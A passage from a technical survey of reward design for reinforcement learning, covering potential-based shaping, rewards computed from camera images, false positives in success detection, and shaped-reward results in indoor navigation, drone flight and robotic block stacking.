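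Designers can't easily tell which additional environments they should consider. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that suggests environments for the designer to check next. In tests with simulated designers, it did better than choosing environments at random or picking the most difficult ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as an almost empty road with two other vehicles, where the autonomous car crashed.

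Each extra environment adds work. According to Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, designers often keep correcting the robot's behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another. They propose writing a separate reward for each environment. The program then treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward, as in inverse reward design, and multiplies the probabilities together.

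In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, trying to make a robot follow a path they had been shown. A second study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and some fragile objects. Across both studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them. When the separate rewards were combined and tested on new environments, the gap from the best possible reward was 69.8% smaller than with the single reward.

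Writing a separate reward for each environment helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as writing one joint reward. In both studies, the designers received a list of features and only had to set the weights. A designer starting from nothing would also have to come up with the features.

### The designer's own route, and the case for potentials

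A reward that specifies how to do a task can keep an agent from finding a better way. Knox and colleagues cite a racing study whose designers rewarded the car for staying in the middle of the track. The designers acknowledged that the car did not take the best racing lines, partly because it always tried to return to the centre.

Potential-based terms should avoid this, since they leave the optimal policy unchanged. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. They first tuned a basic reward for following the commands smoothly without falling. Then they added preferences for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for meeting each preference,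 while the other version used the same quantities as potentials and so rewarded only changes in them.

The designers had picked a target height of 0.60 metres by guesswork. With the direct rewards, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres. With potentials, which left it free to depart from the target, it ran at 0.639 metres and earned slightly more of the basic reward.

The potentials were also much easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each preference from a tenth to ten times its chosen value. Increasing the weights of direct rewards made the robot perform worse at the running task, especially when the reward was for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. With potentials, performance changed little over most of the range. The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the ten runs with them differed less from one another than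 those with direct rewards.

The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the researchers left the discount factor out of the shaping term after finding that it made training unstable. They kept γ = 0.99 for the agent. As in the shortcut that Parr describes, this adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at each step, which is equivalent here to a direct reward at one hundredth of the weight. This small addition can still change which policy is best, but its size helps to explain why a tenfold increase in weight did so little harm.

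The experiment also shows why potentials cannot replace a complete task reward. Without shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. A true potential can help an agent find a straight-legged gait if that gait already earns more of the basic reward. If the inward gait earned more, the theorem guarantees it would stay optimal. A designer who wants straight legs for their own sake has to add a term for them to the task reward, and faces the usual problem of choosing its weight.

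Potentials are only partly safe to reuse in new settings. The theorem holds in any environment, so a potential written for one building cannot make the wrong policy optimal in another, but it may still lead the agent up to a wall there and slow it down. It also cannot fix a task reward that omits lava or penalizes crashes too lightly. The theorem does not guarantee that a potential that works for one learner will work for another. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, adding a constant to the potential decided whether a Q-learner with given starting values found the best policy in time.

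A potential can also be harder to inspect. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) point out that the ideal potential is difficult to interpret because it gives most states a reward of their own. Hand-picked rewards at a few subgoals are easier to read but often change the optimal policy. Their method rewards only a small number of states while ensuring that the agent's best policy is still optimal for the original task. But it requires the optimal policies and action values for that task, so the designer must already have a solution or a good approximation to one.

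### How far the evidence on reuse goes

The studies of reuse cover few tasks. Booth and colleagues used one game with rewards made up of four numbers, and noted that other domains need the same attention. Jeon and colleagues tested one robot in one simulator. Knox and colleagues calculated what published rewards would favour, without training new agents on them. Ratner and colleagues' robots planned paths from a known model instead of learning by trial and error.

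These studies also concern the reward more than the trained policy. They give good reason to expect that a hand-tuned reward will need more work when the learner or the setting changes. None of them tests whether a policy trained on a shaped reward copes worse with an unfamiliar room than one trained on a sparse reward. Testing that would require training both policies to the same level of success in the same rooms and then moving them, unchanged, to new ones.

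## What a reward function needs that an image does not give

Almost every term in the brick-stacking reward depends on a position. Even the simplest shaping term for a robot arm, the negative of the distance from gripper to block, needs two positions. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 brightness values, and neither position is among them.

The image usually contains enough information to locate the block, since a person can find it at a glance. But a reward function is a program, and somebody has to give it a way to convert brightness values into a position in centimetres. The agent's network can learn this conversion using the reward as feedback on which actions worked, but the reward function cannot learn it that way because it produces the reward.

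### Counting the pixels that differ

One way to avoid needing positions is to photograph the finished task and reward the agent for making the camera image resemble the photograph. *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) describes such target images as a more general way to specify visual tasks, since the reward then depends only on pixels.

Suppose the image shows the block as a black square of 3 by 3 pixels on a white table. Let the distance between two images be the number of pixels that differ. If the block is one pixel to the left of its target, three pixels that should be black are white and three that should be white are black, so the distance is 6. The distance is 12 if the block is two pixels away and 18 if it is three pixels away.

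When the block is more than three pixels from its target, the pixel distance between the images stays at 18, so the agent gets no reward for bringing a distant block closer. If the arm knocks the block off the table, only the nine pixels of the empty target differ from the goal image, so the agent gets a higher reward for losing the block than for leaving it two pixels from its target.

The arm is also in the picture. Suppose it covers 40 pixels and stands on the left in the goal photograph. If the arm places the block perfectly and then moves to the right, 80 pixels differ from the goal. Only 18 differ if it stays on the left and never touches the block, so a reward based on this distance would favour doing nothing.

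A goal photograph also specifies details that don't matter. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) gives the example of a robot that should go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the photograph shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may not go to a blue chair next to a red flower. Covering the possible variations can take many photographs, and someone has to arrange the scene for each one.

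### Getting the positions from somewhere else

Robotics researchers have usually recovered the state by other means. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, list several kinds of added sensor. One team had a second robot arm hold the object, so that the gripper's position gave the object's position. Others fixed a motion sensor to a door handle, attached motion-capture markers to objects or placed them on scales.

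These measurements can be precise, but somebody has to install the equipment for each task. Most of the projects had this equipment only during training. Once the robot leaves the laboratory, it has no reward, so it cannot keep learning.

A simulator has the exact position of every object, which is why so many of the experiments described so far used one. The designer can train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to a real robot. The simulator must match the real world closely enough for this to work, and Lin and colleagues point out that the differences are often unknown. The reward is also unavailable after the transfer, because it was computed from the simulator's exact positions.

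A third option is to estimate positions from the image with vision software. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried a standard pretrained object detector, Mask R-CNN, on a simulated table with coloured blocks. It failed to detect the blocks from either a near or a far camera. Such detectors usually need further training on images from the task. Even when a detector finds an object, it can't identify it without having learned a label for it.

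Mahmoudieh and colleagues got further with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They found the part of the image that contributed most to the match with a phrase such as "red block" and took its pixel coordinates. They then wrote rules to turn the coordinates into captions, and used the captions to train a reward model. Under one rule, two objects were "close" if the distance between them was below a threshold. They needed a second camera at the side to tell which of two objects was in front, and a camera tilted down by 45 degrees to tell whether one was inside the other. The designers still had to write the geometry by hand, but in the rules for the captions instead of in the reward.

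### Training with information the robot will not have

Another approach gives the state to a part of the training program that the finished robot doesn't need. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the critic receives the simulator's full state, while the policy, called the actor, receives only a camera image. At each step the simulator draws the image from the state, and the program stores both. After training, the actor can run on a real robot using only the camera. Giving the critic and actor different inputs improved performance significantly and allowed more complex skills to transfer to real robots.

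*Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) describes a related method on a real robot that had to swing a ball into a cup. The robot learned one policy from hand-designed state features and another from images at the same time, and the features sped up learning from the images. Another variant first trains a teacher policy on the state, then trains an image-based policy to copy its actions.

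All of these methods still need the state during training, because it is the extra information they give the critic or the teacher. When the state is available, the designer can also use it to write the usual distance reward. Privileged training therefore lets the finished robot work without exact positions, but computing the reward still requires them.

It is also less clear how well the approach works when the camera misses something important. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that the images in the 2017 experiments showed virtually the whole workspace unobstructed, so they were just a longer description of the compact state. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the 2021 work also showed that a critic given the state can produce biased estimates when the actor's view is incomplete. An agent with a memory may act differently in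 the same state depending on what it saw earlier, so the state alone does not determine how much reward will follow.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that a critic can use less than the full state. It can receive any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates, and an informative signal can improve learning significantly. A designer who can measure only the angle of a door could give the critic that number, but would still have to decide which signals are worth measuring.

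### Distances in a learned representation

A network can also compress each image into a short list of numbers, so that the designer can measure the distance between lists instead of pixels. An autoencoder, for example, learns to redraw an image from its compressed version, and to do this accurately it may need to record the large arm more carefully than the small block. Lin and colleagues note that distances in such a representation are not guaranteed to make a suitable reward. If the network is wrong about some images, the agent can learn to produce those images.

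CLIP has a similar weakness when its score is used directly as the reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested it on a sequence of images for the phrase "inverted pendulum", and the score rose correctly as the pendulum approached the upright position. For a yellow object close to a blue object, the score rose as the objects approached each other but dropped in the image where they were closest. An agent maximising that score would do best to stop just before finishing the task. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that CLIP recognised the objects well but was poor at judging their spatial arrangement, which a distance reward has to measure.

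### Rope, cloth, food and liquids

Most of these methods assume that a few numbers describe the state. That works for a rigid block, because its position and orientation determine where every part is. Rope and cloth bend, so the program has to track each part separately. In a simulated task by Lin and colleagues, the goal for a rope of 15 links takes 30 numbers, while the goal for the tip of an arm takes three.

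Measuring the full state of a cloth would require sensors all over it, and folding it would hide some of the markers from the cameras. Sensors are even harder to attach to food or loose grains. A liquid has no permanent parts to mark, and a scale can measure how much has reached a bowl but not where the rest went. Vision software can fit a deformable three-dimensional model to the image, but somebody has to supply the model, and Lin and colleagues describe the fitting as often slow and error-prone. Simulation is difficult for a similar reason, since it must reproduce how the material bends, sticks or flows.

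Even with exact measurements, the designer of a reward function has to choose what to compare. Suppose a straight rope has 15 markers 10 centimetres apart and lies along the target line, but with its ends swapped. The markers are on average about 75 centimetres from their target positions. If the task only requires a straight rope on that line, it is already complete. The designer has to decide whether the two ends are interchangeable, and an image of a plain rope may not show which end is which.

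### False successes do more harm than missed ones

If graded distances are this hard to obtain, the designer may use a success-or-failure reward instead. That reward must also come from the image, and Lin and colleagues ask which kinds of mistakes in it are tolerable.

They write S⁺(g) for the set of states close enough to the goal state g to count as success. The true reward for arriving in state s′ is

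r(s′, g) = R⁺ if s′ is in S⁺(g), and R⁻ otherwise,

where R⁺ is larger than R⁻. A program that has only images uses a substitute,

r̂(o′, o_g) = R⁺ if o′ is in Ô⁺(o_g), and R⁻ otherwise,

where o′ is the new image, o_g is the goal image and Ô⁺(o_g) is the set of images that the program accepts as a match. A *false positive* occurs when the program accepts an image although the state behind it is a failure. A *false negative* occurs when it rejects an image of a success. Without a perfect state estimator, any such reward makes at least one of these mistakes.

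Lin and colleagues compared false positives with false negatives by training a simulated arm to reach points in space. They corrupted an otherwise correct reward function by randomly marking either failures as successes or successes as failures. The arm still learned when the reward function missed a very large share of the successes, but its performance fell sharply when the rate of false positives rose.

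At equal rates, missed successes and wrongly accepted failures reduce the average difference in reward between success and failure by the same amount. Success is rare, which probably explains much of the asymmetry. Suppose one in every 1,000 states an untrained arm visits is a success. A program that misses 90% of successes gives few rewards, but all of them are real. A program that wrongly accepts 1% of failures gives about ten false rewards for every real one.

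A camera-based reward may be worse than this experiment suggests. Random errors don't favour any particular wrong position, but a vision program tends to make the same mistake about the same image every time. If the program reports success whenever the gripper hides the empty target, the agent can earn the reward reliably by holding the gripper there.

### A reward for an exact match

Lin and colleagues therefore chose a reward that should never give a false positive. The agent receives R⁺ only if its image matches the goal image pixel for pixel. This practically never happens in a continuous world, so they combine the reward with goal relabelling, which uses images the agent did reach as goals.

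When the learner draws a stored step for training, it replaces the goal with the next image 45% of the time, which makes the step a success. Another 45% of the time, it uses an image from later in the same attempt, so that knowledge of how to reach a goal can spread to earlier steps. It keeps the original goal the remaining 10% of the time. This mix keeps successes and failures roughly balanced.

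Many of the steps marked as failures are false negatives, because an image can differ slightly from the goal image even when the task is complete. The learner tries to filter these out by discarding steps marked as failures if their estimated Q-values are too high. An agent that is at the goal and stays there has a return of R⁺/(1 − γ), while an agent that needs at least one more step can get at most R⁻ + γR⁺/(1 − γ). In the rope task, the rewards were 1 and −1 and γ was 2/3, so these values are 3 and 1, and the learner discards a step marked as a failure if its estimated Q-value is above 2.

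With this reward, the Q-value depends only on d, the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal:

Q = γᵈ(R⁺ − R⁻)/(1 − γ) + R⁻/(1 − γ).

The value falls with each additional step, so the agent is in effect estimating its distance to the goal in actions instead of pixels or centimetres. Like the shortest-path distance in a maze, this distance accounts for obstacles, but the agent has to learn it from experience.

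Requiring an exact match can make the agent take a longer route than necessary. If the quickest route to any acceptable state takes t steps, and moving between two acceptable states never takes more than D steps, the agent needs at most t + D steps to reach an exact match. With t = 20 and D = 2, the delay is at most 10%.

In the rope task, a simulated robot had three pushes to bring a rope into the arrangement shown in a goal image. The exact-match reward did nearly as well as a reward computed from the rope's true state. Rewards from an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a third learned representation did not produce reasonable accuracy. Filtering was essential for the rope, while balancing mattered more in two simpler reaching tasks. Lin and colleagues also trained a real arm from camera images, but only to reach points in space. Each experiment used only two random seeds.

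The goals in the rope task were also easy to reach, because the program created each one by giving the rope two random pushes from its starting arrangement. An agent that rarely moves the rope anywhere useful would have fewer helpful images to relabel.

An exact match never gives a false positive if each image corresponds to only one state. But when the gripper hides part of the rope, two different arrangements can produce the same image, and one of them may be a failure. The method needs no state estimator, but the image must still show the parts of the scene that determine success.

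### Whether a potential computed from images keeps the guarantee

Hidden information has also led to a disagreement about whether potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies when the potential is learned from images. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress from two camera images and used the score as a potential. They write that the guarantee of policy invariance does not apply, because an image is only a partial observation of the state. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) also learn a potential from images, but they say that shaping with it preserves the optimal policies.

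The sum of the shaping rewards over an attempt supports Müller and Kudenko, as it did for agents that saw only a few squares of a grid. The shaping reward still subtracts each potential one step after adding it, whether or not the image shows the block. If the final potential is zero, only the first image affects this sum, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, prove a more general version in which the potential can depend on any variables, including everything that has happened earlier in training. For an attempt that ends at step N, the expected value of

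γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

must not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. A camera-based potential meets this condition if Φ_N is zero, because the camera takes its image before the agent acts.

Krack and colleagues are concerned that their model gives the same potential to two states that look alike. The 1999 theorem allows this, since it holds for any function of the state, even a constant one. In their experiments, the policy received the positions of the robot and the objects, and only the potential came from images. If the cameras and lighting are fixed, a simulator always draws the same image for the same state, so the potential is a function of the state and the theorem applies, as long as the potential is zero at the end of an attempt.

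The Bellman proof assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what follows. This assumption can fail for a learner that treats the image itself as the state. Two identical images can have different states behind them, so what follows may also depend on something the agent saw ten steps earlier. The theorem then does not show which Q-values the learner will settle on. Shaping still does not change the ranking of policies, but the learner may be unable to find the best one, with or without shaping.

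Krack and colleagues note that a memory can restore the theoretical guarantee. An agent that remembers what it has seen can form a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each possible state. Eck, Soh and colleagues extended shaping to planning with belief states in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) explains that the usual argument still applies, because a function of the belief shifts the Q-values of all available actions equally.

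A camera-based program can still lose the guarantee if it computes rewards from inconsistent scores. Suppose the model scores a motionless scene 0.6 from the front camera and 0.4 from the side camera. If the program uses the front camera for the state the agent enters and the side camera for the state it leaves, the agent receives a reward of nearly 0.2 per step for standing still. Each state's score is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves, and the two cancel only if the program uses the same score both times.

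The program also has to know when an attempt has ended so that it can set the potential to zero, and detecting this can require the state. In a maze experiment by Edwards and colleagues, the agent was given its goal only as a sign-language gesture or a spoken command. They let each attempt run for 1,000 steps, because ending it at the goal would have required knowing where the goal was.

The guarantee also doesn't cover scores used directly as a reward. Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to choose which of two images was closer to the goal, and trained a network to produce scores that matched these choices. They compared shaping with the scores as a potential to RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses such scores directly as a reward, here added to the sparse reward. Direct use interfered with learning in three of five robot tasks, while shaping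 with a potential beat the sparse reward in all five.

In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. Over 20 runs on a door-opening task, the agents started slowly but still learned to maximise the task reward, and eventually did better than agents with the sparse reward alone. They suggest that even misleading shaping may have made the agents explore more. In all of these experiments, as in Krack and colleagues' work, the policy received exact positions, so the results don't show how well an agent learns when it also has to act from images.

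### What the critic has to learn

With shaping, the critic has to estimate V − Φ instead of V. How much harder this is depends on how the program computes Φ. If the program uses the same image that the critic receives, the critic has the information it needs, though it still has to learn a complicated function. If the program uses a simulator's exact state, Φ may depend on information that isn't in the image.

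Suppose a box hides part of the table from the camera. The block may lie behind it in a good place, with a potential of 0.8, or in a bad one, with a potential of 0.2, and both places produce the same image. The agent has never completed the task, so V is 0 everywhere, and the correct shaped values are −0.8 and −0.2. A critic without memory must output the same value for both places, and if they are equally common, its best estimate is −0.5.

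Suppose the arm now pushes the block behind the box from a visible place where the potential is 0.5 and the critic's estimate of −0.5 is correct. Ignoring discounting, a push to the good place earns a shaping reward of 0.3. The critic's estimate stays at −0.5, so the push appears to have gone 0.3 better than expected. If the critic's input included the block's position, its estimate would fall by 0.3 to −0.8, which would exactly cancel the reward.

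When the arm later moves the block from the good place to another visible place with a potential of 0.5, the error reverses. The move appears to have gone 0.3 worse than expected, even if it was needed to reach the target. The two errors cancel over the whole attempt, but PPO gives more weight to the steps soon after each action, so the policy may learn from one error well before the other corrects it.

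This can also help, because the agent can learn from the shaping reward that one hidden place is better than the other, which it couldn't learn from the image. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that this benefit and the critic's harder task may have cancelled each other out in their limited-view experiment.

A designer who can compute the potential from the exact state can also give it to the critic as an input. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* shows that giving the critic a state-dependent signal like this need not bias the policy's updates. A potential computed from the agent's own images uses only information the critic already has, but it cannot supply information that the camera missed. Müller and Kudenko note that a fixed two-dimensional view may make it impossible to tell which of two states is closer to the goal.

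## Results from navigation, flight, games and manipulation from images

Shaped rewards have often worked for agents that act from camera images, and some of the gains are large. In most of these successes, however, the program that computed the reward used a map, a simulator's records or the rules of a puzzle instead of the images.

### Searching rooms for an object

Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, trained agents to find household objects in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. The usual reward for this task is a large positive reward at the target and a small penalty for every other step. An earlier method added a partial reward for spotting a "parent" object, a large object that tends to be near the target, such as a table when the target is a mug. That partial reward was constant up to a distance of one metre and zero beyond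 it.

Madhavan and colleagues made the partial reward depend on distance and also gave it for the target itself. With the target's reward written R_t, it is

R_t × Pr(t | p) × 0.1 × (1 − 0.15d),

where Pr(t | p) expresses how closely the parent object p goes with the target t, and d is the distance to the object in metres. The last two factors come to 0.07 at two metres and 0.04 at four. The simulator's depth map supplied d.

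A second version did without depth. It used the area of the box that outlines the object in the image, and replaced the last two factors with

0.1 × (1 − √(A₁/A₂)),

where A₁ is the area when the agent first saw the object and A₂ is the area now. Halving the distance to an object makes its outline about four times as large, which gives 0.1 × (1 − ½) = 0.05. The formula therefore estimates what share of the original distance the agent has covered.

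The table shows average success rates over five runs, in per cent, for four navigation models.

| Model | Binary reward | Shaping by depth | Shaping by box area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 33.1 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| SAVN | 34.7 | 32.2 | 39.6 |
| MJOLNIR-O | 58.8 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| MJOLNIR-R | 65.5 | 77.1 | 69.7 |

The depth version raised the best model's success rate by almost 12 points, and by 17 points in searches where the shortest route took at least five steps. It slightly lowered the rates of the two weaker models. The box-area version helped all four models, but helped the best one less.

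The agents also took longer routes. SPL, a common navigation score, averages the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken, counting failures as zero. For the best model, SPL fell from 24.4% with the binary reward to 15.0% with depth shaping. Dividing by the success rates gives an average ratio of about 0.37 before and 0.19 after, so successful routes became roughly twice as long relative to the shortest path. Madhavan and colleagues suggest that the agents explored around parent objects before heading for the target, and they don't regard this as a major drawback. Because the partial reward does not come from a potential, such detours could increase the agent's total reward.

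### Shortest-path rewards when the goal is a known point

Madhavan and colleagues avoided using the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path around obstacles, because few environments outside certain simulators can supply it. One such simulator is Habitat, which simulates scanned buildings. When an agent in Habitat has to reach a given point, designers usually reward each reduction in this distance.

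*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) uses a reward of this type. At each step, the agent receives the reduction in its geodesic distance to the goal, minus a penalty of 0.0001. It also receives 2.5 for reaching the goal. Without the distance term, the agent failed completely. Computing this term requires the true map, but only during training, because the trained agent no longer needs a reward.

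The shaping reward may be needed only early in training. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), a reward based on distance first led agents to the goal, where they discovered the large reward for arriving. They kept going there after the designers had phased out the distance reward.

This reward is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = −d, but it leaves out the discount factor, a shortcut that Parr describes. The shortcut adds a small penalty at every step, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and ten metres from the goal. The penalty shrinks as the agent nears the goal, so it also encourages the agent to get there, which may be why the shortcut causes little trouble here.

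An agent can be given a photograph of the goal instead of its coordinates. *Think before Go* (2026) describes a reward for this task that combines the reduction in geodesic distance with a reward for turning towards the view in the photograph once the agent is within a metre of the goal. According to the paper, agents in corridors that look alike can fall into turning left and right or retracing their steps, and the distance signal then becomes small and noisy. An agent that goes back and forth gains nothing under this reward, but it loses only the small penalty per step.

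### When the agent has to find the goal first

The shortest path is a less suitable guide when the agent has to search. In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), an agent enters an unfamiliar building and must find any object of a named type, such as a television. The reward is still based on the shortest path to a television, even though the agent cannot know where the television is.

Suppose the agent stands in a hall with a door on each side, and the television is behind the right-hand door. If it walks four metres into the left-hand room to look, it loses 4 units of reward on the way in and regains them on the way out. In a new building, the agent cannot tell which door will lead to the loss, so looking is sensible. In a training building that it visits thousands of times, going through the right-hand door always earns reward immediately, and the agent can learn the layout instead of learning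 to search.

*THDA* (Maksymets, Cartillier and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual reward penalises exploration and, with a limited number of training buildings, encourages agents to memorise them. It reports that large-scale training produced a success rate of 94% in the training buildings but only 8% in the validation set. Its replacement, ExploreTillSeen, rewards the agent for exploring until it sees the target and then for reaching it quickly. The paper also blames the shortage of training data, and inserts extra objects into the buildings to create more tasks. The gap between 94% and 8% is evidence of memorising, but it doesn't show how much of the memorising was caused by the reward and how much by the shortage of data.

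Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) also used an exploration reward in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*. They combined it with extra prediction tasks and reached 24.5% success on the Habitat ObjectNav Challenge, a 37% relative improvement over the previous best. Because they report the two additions together, this figure does not show how much the reward contributed.

*Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) leaves the distance to the target out of its reward. The agent received 1 for success, a small reward for distance travelled, a penalty for collisions and a bonus for reaching places away from all its earlier positions. Without the bonus, the agent learned to spin on the spot, which avoids collisions. Even this reward required information beyond the image, because the program kept a list of the agent's positions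 to decide what counted as a new place.

In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to search buildings and rewarded it only for success. The agent received colour images, along with its position and heading relative to where it started. Training from scratch failed because almost every attempt earned zero reward, so they first trained the policy to imitate people who had steered virtual robots through such searches. With 20,000 demonstrations, imitation alone succeeded in 52.0% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings. Reinforcement learning with the sparse reward then raised this to 61.9%, and their best agent reached 65.0%. The sparse reward saved the work of designing a dense one, but people spent about 2,378 hours steering robots to produce the full set of 77,000 demonstrations.

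Ramrakhya and colleagues also tried replacing the human demonstrations with free, automatically generated shortest paths. Agents that started from human demonstrations did better after reinforcement learning, even when imitation had brought both groups to the same success rate on the training tasks. This fits the objection to shortest-path rewards, because a shortest path contains no examples of searching.

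A distance reward can still help with ObjectNav if another term rewards exploration. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, trained policies that did not act directly on camera images. An object detector labelled the images, the system combined them with depth readings into a map seen from above, and the policy chose where on the map to go next. One reward combined exploration with distance to the target. The other combined exploration with a reward for success and a penalty per step. The version with distance succeeded in 85.2% of attempts and the other in 83.8%, with SPL at 45.8% and 43.3%. (The accompanying text puts the gain in success at 0.8 points, while the table gives 1.4.)

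That difference is small, and the two rewards differ in more than the distance term. The object detector mattered more than the choice of reward. With a simple rule that sent the robot towards corners of its map, adjusting the detector to these buildings raised success from 77.7% to 83.8%, as high as the learned policy with the second reward. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts by hand and traced 68 of the 120 failures to detection errors, most often a bed mistaken for a sofa. Human experts using the same maps succeeded 98% of the time.

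### A drone that must not fly into a dead end

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, found that the distance measure had a much larger effect. They trained a four-rotor drone to fly through dense obstacles. The policy received a 100-by-60-pixel depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, along with the drone's velocity, tilt, altitude and displacement from the target. It also had a memory of earlier observations.

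Before training, a program used a complete map to compute the length of the shortest obstacle-free path to the goal from each cell of a three-dimensional grid. The drone then received a reward at each step for reducing that length. A second version of the reward used straight-line distance instead. The drone trained in simulation with 1,000 copies flying at once, and the map was not used after training.

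The table shows success rates, in per cent, in eight unfamiliar scenes with 50 flights in each.

| Training reward | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75 | 35.00 | 21.25 | 0 |
| Shortest path | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Shortest path and safety term | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| Same reward, with a safety filter in flight | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

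The advantage of using the shortest path instead of straight-line distance grew from about 10 points at 3 metres per second to almost 44 points at 9 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues explain that straight-line distance makes the drone short-sighted, so it flies into traps such as U-shaped obstacles. The agent at the end of a corridor fails in the same way, but here the policy has learned the behaviour in training and repeats it in new scenes.

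The safety term penalizes the drone based on its distance from obstacles and how fast it approaches them. It adds the rate at which the drone's clearance is changing to a multiple of its clearance beyond a safety margin. If the sum is negative, it becomes the penalty, with a limit of −2. Suppose the margin is 0.2 metres, the multiple is 2, and the drone is one metre from a pole. Approaching at 1 metre per second gives −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so there is no penalty. Approaching at 3 metres per second gives a penalty of −3 + 1.6 = −1.4.

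This term helped a lot at 3 and 5 metres per second but hurt slightly at 7 and 9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the drone's momentum, which makes its distance from obstacles so sensitive to each command that the policy has trouble learning strict limits from rewards. They therefore add a filter that uses obstacle positions from the depth camera to correct dangerous commands during flight. On a real drone, the complete system succeeded in eight of ten indoor flights at 7 metres per second through the most cluttered course.

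The comparison is strong evidence that the distance measure matters, but it does not test exact potential-based shaping, because the reward lacked the discount factor and had upper and lower limits at each step. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, most of the evidence for distances that account for obstacles comes from rewards that do not follow the exact formula. The drone also had less to work out from its images than many robots do, because a depth image gives distances directly and the policy received the target's direction as numbers.

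### Blocks seen from above

Progress is easier to measure when the agent sees a table of blocks from above. In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to stack four cubes or put four in a row. The agent saw colour and depth images from a fixed camera, converted into a view from above in which each pixel covered about 2 by 2 millimetres. It chose a pixel, one of 16 gripper angles, and whether to grasp, push or place.

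The basic reward was 1 for a successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for a successful push, whether or not the action helped with the larger task. In one run, the arm repeatedly picked up an object and put it back in the same place. Its grasps succeeded 99% of the time, but it completed no trials.

Hundt and colleagues then set the reward to zero for any action that reversed progress, such as knocking over a stack, and reset the scene. In a further version, they multiplied the reward by the share of the task completed. Stacking the second cube earned 0.5, the third 0.75 and the fourth 1. The table shows the lower and higher results of two tests after 20,000 training actions. Efficiency is the smallest possible number of actions divided by the number used.

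| Reward | Stacks completed | Efficiency | Rows completed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2–13% | 1–2% | 0–13% | 0–1% |
| Zero when progress reverses | 90–95% | 8–23% | 94–98% | 19–43% |
| Scaled by progress | 98% | 38–52% | 96–98% | 34–57% |

An agent that received only a discounted reward from the end of each attempt built no stacks of four in the same number of actions. Hundt and colleagues expect it would have learned eventually, with orders of magnitude more training.

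The progress reward is not potential-based, so an agent could in principle remove the top cube for a reward of zero and then earn the placement reward again. Resetting the scene after a reversal prevents this during training. The reward weights still mattered. In a version that also ruled out actions certain to fail, such as grasping where the depth image shows nothing, the agent completed 99% of its trials when a push earned 0.1, but 27% when a push earned 1.

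A sensor in the gripper detected successful grasps, and a placement counted as successful if the stack got higher or the row longer. These measurements don't require a simulator. Hundt and colleagues also trained an arm from scratch to stack on a real table, and it completed 82% of its trials after about 2,500 actions. Policies they trained in simulation completed every stack on the real arm. The authors name the need for intermediate rewards as the method's main limitation.

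### An exact reward and an ambiguous picture

An overhead view does not always make the state of a task obvious to the agent. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues gave a simulated arm a seemingly easier task, stacking one red block on another. The agent received a colour image from above and chose a pixel at which to pick or place. It also learned from stored successful demonstrations.

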